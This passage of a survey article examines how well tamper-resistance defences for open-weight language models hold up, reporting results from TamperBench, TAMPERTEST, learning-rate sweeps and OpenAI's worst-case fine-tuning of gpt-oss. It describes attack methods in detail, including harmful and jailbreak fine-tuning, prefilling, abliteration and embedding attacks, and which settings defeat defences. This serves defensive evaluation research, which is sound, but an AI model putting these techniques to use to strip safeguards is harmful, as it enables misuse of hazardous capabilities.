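- They changed the settings slightly. The original attacks on TAR that they repeated ran for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002, which stayed constant apart from a short warm-up in one case. The new attacks kept the number of steps and the peak rate, but raised the rate gradually over the first 100 steps and then lowered it along a curve. One of them also replaced the hazardous biology text with text that TAR's training was supposed to leave alone.
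- They changed the template that wraps each question during the evaluation.

None of these changes requires understanding how the defences work, so an attacker could make them by accident. Qi and colleagues also found side effects that the original tests had missed, and cases where a model's accuracy on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge didn't show whether it had lost that knowledge.

Qi and colleagues say both defences may still make attacks harder, but they advise making narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim about a model would specify the attacker's methods, data and compute. The claim for TAR did become narrower. According to Qi and colleagues, it originally covered attacks of up to 5,000 steps, whereas the published abstract by Tamirisa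 and colleagues refers to "hundreds of steps".

### Varying the learning rate

Rosati and colleagues tested ten earlier defences at several learning rates in the paper that introduced SpecDef, a defence that makes training unstable. They fine-tuned each model to restore hazardous biology knowledge and counted the steps until its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 60%. The table gives averages over three random seeds for some of the models. If a model never reached 60%, the table gives its accuracy after 510 steps, when the runs ended.

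| Model | Rate 0.000001 | Rate 0.000005 | Rate 0.00001 | Rate 0.00003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 93 steps | 30 steps | 20 steps | 10 steps |
| RMU | Not reached (55.8%) | 40 steps | 30 steps | 23 steps |
| RepNoise | Not reached (46.8%) | 40 steps | 30 steps | 33 steps |
| NPO with SAM | Not reached (45.6%) | 73 steps | 43 steps | 63 steps |
| TAR | Not reached (30.7%) | 126 steps | 66 steps | 66 steps |
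| *Deep Ignorance* (filtered pre-training data) | Not given | Not given | Not reached (47.6%) | 126 steps |

At the lowest rate, accuracy barely moved from its starting value of 29.0%, so a researcher who tried only that rate would have concluded that TAR works very well. At ten times that rate, the attack succeeded in 66 steps. At the three higher rates in the table, the attack took roughly three to seven times as many steps against TAR as against the undefended model. Some of that delay arose because the undefended model started at 48.2% and had less to learn.

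The result for *Deep Ignorance* looks very different from O'Brien and colleagues' own finding that filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The two tests may measure different things, because O'Brien and colleagues had dropped questions that a model could answer from the options alone. In the sweep, their model started at 40.8%, well above guessing, so part of its rise to 60% could come from better test-taking rather than recovered knowledge.

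Rosati and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, so they had reason to look hard for weaknesses in the others. But the attack was ordinary fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates, and anyone with the released models can repeat it.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduced PATCHER, tested it more thoroughly in some respects, using five random seeds, three sources of harmful data and attacks of 2,000 steps. However, the main tests used a single learning rate, 0.00001, and a model with only 1.5 billion weights. Testing at one rate can mislead, as TAR's result at the lowest rate shows. No independent group appears to have published tests of PATCHER across a range of learning rates, so its resistance to a determined attacker is largely unknown.

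The number of steps can also make an attack sound stronger than it is. PATCHER's test attacker used batches of four, and one example in five was harmful, so the model saw harmful examples about 1,600 times over 2,000 steps. An attacker who takes 100 steps with batches of 16, all of them harmful, shows the model harmful examples just as many times.

### Searching for the worst attack

In *TamperBench*, an automated search plays the part of the attacker. The researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights:

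- Two kinds of benign fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one that updates every weight, imitate accidental damage.
- Three kinds train on openly harmful data, using LoRA, full updates, or full updates on a French translation.
- Three kinds of jailbreak-tuning add a jailbreak to the harmful training examples, so that the model learns to give in to it. They use backdoors, changes of style and competing objectives.
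- An embedding attack leaves the weights alone and optimises the internal vectors that represent part of the prompt.

The search ran 40 trials for each pair of model and fine-tuning attack. It varied the learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001, the length of the attack between 16 and 1,024 steps, the learning-rate schedule, the chat template and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. The researchers tried only one configuration of the embedding attack because it took seven to eight times as much compute to run, so its results probably understate what it can do.

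The search maximised the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when a model complies with a harmful request in a specific and convincing way. The researchers then threw out every trial that lowered the model's original score by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. They kept the most harmful of the remaining trials.

This cap matters because an attack can also damage the model's capabilities. Without the cap, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests but would probably have been of little use to an attacker.

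Even with the cap, every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives was the most damaging attack for 14 of the 21. Its average score was 0.84, so an attacker loses little by using the simplest method, ordinary harmful fine-tuning, which averaged 0.82 with full updates and 0.81 with LoRA.

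Smaller models scored slightly lower. After malicious attacks, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the version with 8 billion. The difference came from the small model's vaguer, less convincing harmful answers rather than from resistance, since the two models refused about equally often, 12% and 10% of the time.

Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where LoRA fine-tuning with 30 trials and only 64 harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

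These scores are lower limits on the harm an attacker could do. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the highest score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. The main tests used 1,350 examples, and a patient attacker could collect more.

### Defended models under the same search

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended and released. The undefended model's worst-case score was 0.88. CRL, which trains the model to group its internal representations of harmful requests together, scored 0.87. It did better after benign fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with the undefended model's 0.35.

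TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, the largest improvement. However, its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for guessing. Part of this loss came from poor instruction-following, as 22% of its responses didn't include an option letter. When a language model graded the responses by their content, the score rose only to 0.24, so TAR had also made the model less able to answer correctly.

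The cap on lost capability is relative to each model's own starting score, so an attacker had to keep the undefended model above about 0.41, but the TAR model only above about 0.16. Requiring both attacked models to be equally capable might have favoured TAR more on harmfulness, but it would also have made clear that the TAR model isn't capable, with or without an attack.

The TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious attacks, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so TAR's benefit wasn't only a side effect of this damage. The size of the benefit depended on the judge. With a second judge, a small model that can run locally, the average score after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model.

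The researchers also built seven defences themselves and applied each to three models, using the settings from the original papers. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

T-Vaccine and a data-cleaning method called CTRL fared worse. They cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet harmfulness after malicious attacks still averaged at least 0.70. CTRL's cleaning step may not have caused its drop, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data mixture without that step gave an equally poor score. The original T-Vaccine tests measured usefulness only after fine-tuning on a customer's task, so they wouldn't have revealed T-Vaccine's drop.

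### When the attacker is weaker

Some of these defences were never meant to stop an attacker who trains only on harmful data. *TamperBench* therefore tested a weaker LoRA attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. It first searched for the most damaging attack of this kind against the undefended model, then tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR to resist that attack, and finally repeated the search against the defended models.

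Tuning the defences helped in several cases. Tuning Booster lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. Tuning TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of six cases, the tuned defences also damaged the model less than the default settings did. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the reduction in MMLU-Pro score caused by Booster shrank from 0.14 to 0.08.

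Every version of both defences still ended at 0.82 or higher against the full-strength LoRA attack. The weak attack resembles an accident, or a customer of a fine-tuning service uploading mostly benign data. Defences with tuned settings could be useful there, although an 8-point loss in general ability is a lot to impose on customers who never intended harm. The full-strength result is the relevant one for open weights, because the attacker can choose the stronger attack.

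### Scoring the whole fine-tuning run

A test that looks only at the end of an attack gives the same result for a model that failed at step 50 and one that failed at step 400. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead measure safety and capability every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. Safety is one minus the accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two and add up the results over the run:

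$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

The published values of the tamper resistance integral (TRI) appear to be averages over the run, which corresponds to setting $T$ to 1. Suppose two models both have a constant capability of 0.6, and each model's safety drops from 0.75 to 0.4 when its defence fails. The TRI is 0.41 for the model whose defence fails after 80% of the run and 0.26 for the one whose defence fails after 10%.

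Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini scored highest of the 11 models, at 0.358, although it had no special defence against tampering. A Llama-3-8B model with latent adversarial training, which perturbs the model's activations during training, scored 0.321. The undefended comparison model, the slightly newer Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.316. The difference is too small to mean much, because each test used only 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points at an accuracy of 60%.

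TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. Its average safety was 0.917, and its average capability was 0.144. A safety score of 0.917 means the model answered only 8.3% of the hazardous questions correctly. A model that merely lacked the knowledge would get about 25% right by guessing, for a safety score of about 0.75. The TAR model probably often failed to give a valid answer, which fits the missing letters in *TamperBench*. Multiplying safety by capability correctly kept a broken model from getting a high score here.

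Because the score is a product, high capability can make up for poor safety. A model with a safety of 0.4 and a capability of 0.8 scores 0.32, while one with a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.4 scores 0.30. The first ranks higher even though it gets 60% of the hazardous questions right. An average over the run is also a poor measure of the worst case, since an attacker can save the model at whichever step suits them best. The TRI is more useful for measuring how long a defence delays an attack than whether it stops one.

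### Tampering that needs no training

All these measures mainly test resistance to fine-tuning. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can also write its system prompt, supply the opening words of its answer (prefilling), or suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal. These methods take much less compute than fine-tuning.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper, argues that testing fine-tuning alone misses a large part of the problem. The researchers tested three models: Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-weight model whose pre-training included safety training, and a 1-billion-weight Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The share of harmful answers rose substantially when they used malicious system prompts with prefilling, and when they removed refusals from the model's internal representations. The paper recommends testing prompts, representations and weights separately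 before release.

A defence against fine-tuning may also help against attacks that require no training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), attack success rates against TAR ranged from 9%, for prefilling on one set of requests, to 62%, for abliteration (which edits out refusals) on another. TAR did better than both the undefended model and SEAM, a self-destructive defence. But both attacks made the TAR model considerably more harmful than it was on release, in some cases several times as harmful. An attacker who can get a 62% success rate without training has little reason to fine-tune the model.

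Most inventors of these defences claimed only to resist fine-tuning, so a defence can fail such a test without contradicting their claims. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know whether it resists other attacks.

### Worst-case fine-tuning before release

A developer can also estimate how dangerous a model would become if an attack succeeded. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes such a test, run on gpt-oss before its release. The researchers acted as a capable attacker and fine-tuned the model to be as good as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent to solve capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden target.

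Both versions performed worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased biological capabilities, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

This approach doesn't depend on any safeguard holding, which makes it more cautious than a test of resistance. It also used a developer's expertise and training environments, which most attackers lack. Its weakness is that it compares the model with others available at the time. The developer can't withdraw the weights once they are released, so an attacker can fine-tune them years later with better data, methods and tools. OpenAI also judged its own model, and a different developer might choose a more forgiving comparison.

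Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (March 2026) that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model for which anyone had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### Claimed and independently observed resistance

Casper and colleagues also compared the resistance that defence papers report with what other groups find. The papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other researchers, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps, and ordinary safety training and unlearning lasted only dozens. Methods that withstood more fine-tuning usually left the model with much less general knowledge or fluency. Casper's group includes people who worked on TAR and on two of the critical evaluations that followed, so this isn't only the view of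 outsiders.

Part of the gap comes from comparing steps with examples, because a step usually contains many examples. With batches of 32, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, about as many as some of the papers claim to resist. But a large gap remains when the units match. TAR's first version claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps, but Rosati and colleagues overcame it in 66 steps at two of their five learning rates.

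A longer delay may not help much either. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They say it is unclear whether obtaining good training data would be a more serious obstacle.

### Reading a claim of resistance

These questions help in judging a reported result:

1. **Attacker's budget:** How many harmful examples did the attacker use in total, and what did the attack cost? The number of steps means little without the batch size, or without the number of steps that an undefended model withstands.
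2. **Search:** Did the attacker try a wide range of learning rates, schedules and templates, with both LoRA and full updates and several random seeds? Look for the result of the worst run, since an average can hide it.
3. **Data:** Did any of the harmful examples come from a source that the defender had never used? Success against familiar data may not carry over.
4. **Capability limit:** How useful was the model before and after the attack? If it scores below guessing on a multiple-choice test, check whether it is giving valid answers.
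5. **Adaptive testing:** Did anyone design an attack with full knowledge of the defence, or try changes that need no training? If not, the result covers only attackers who don't respond to the defence.
6. **Independence:** Has a group without a competing method attacked the released weights? Until one has, the reported figure is best read as an upper limit on the model's resistance.
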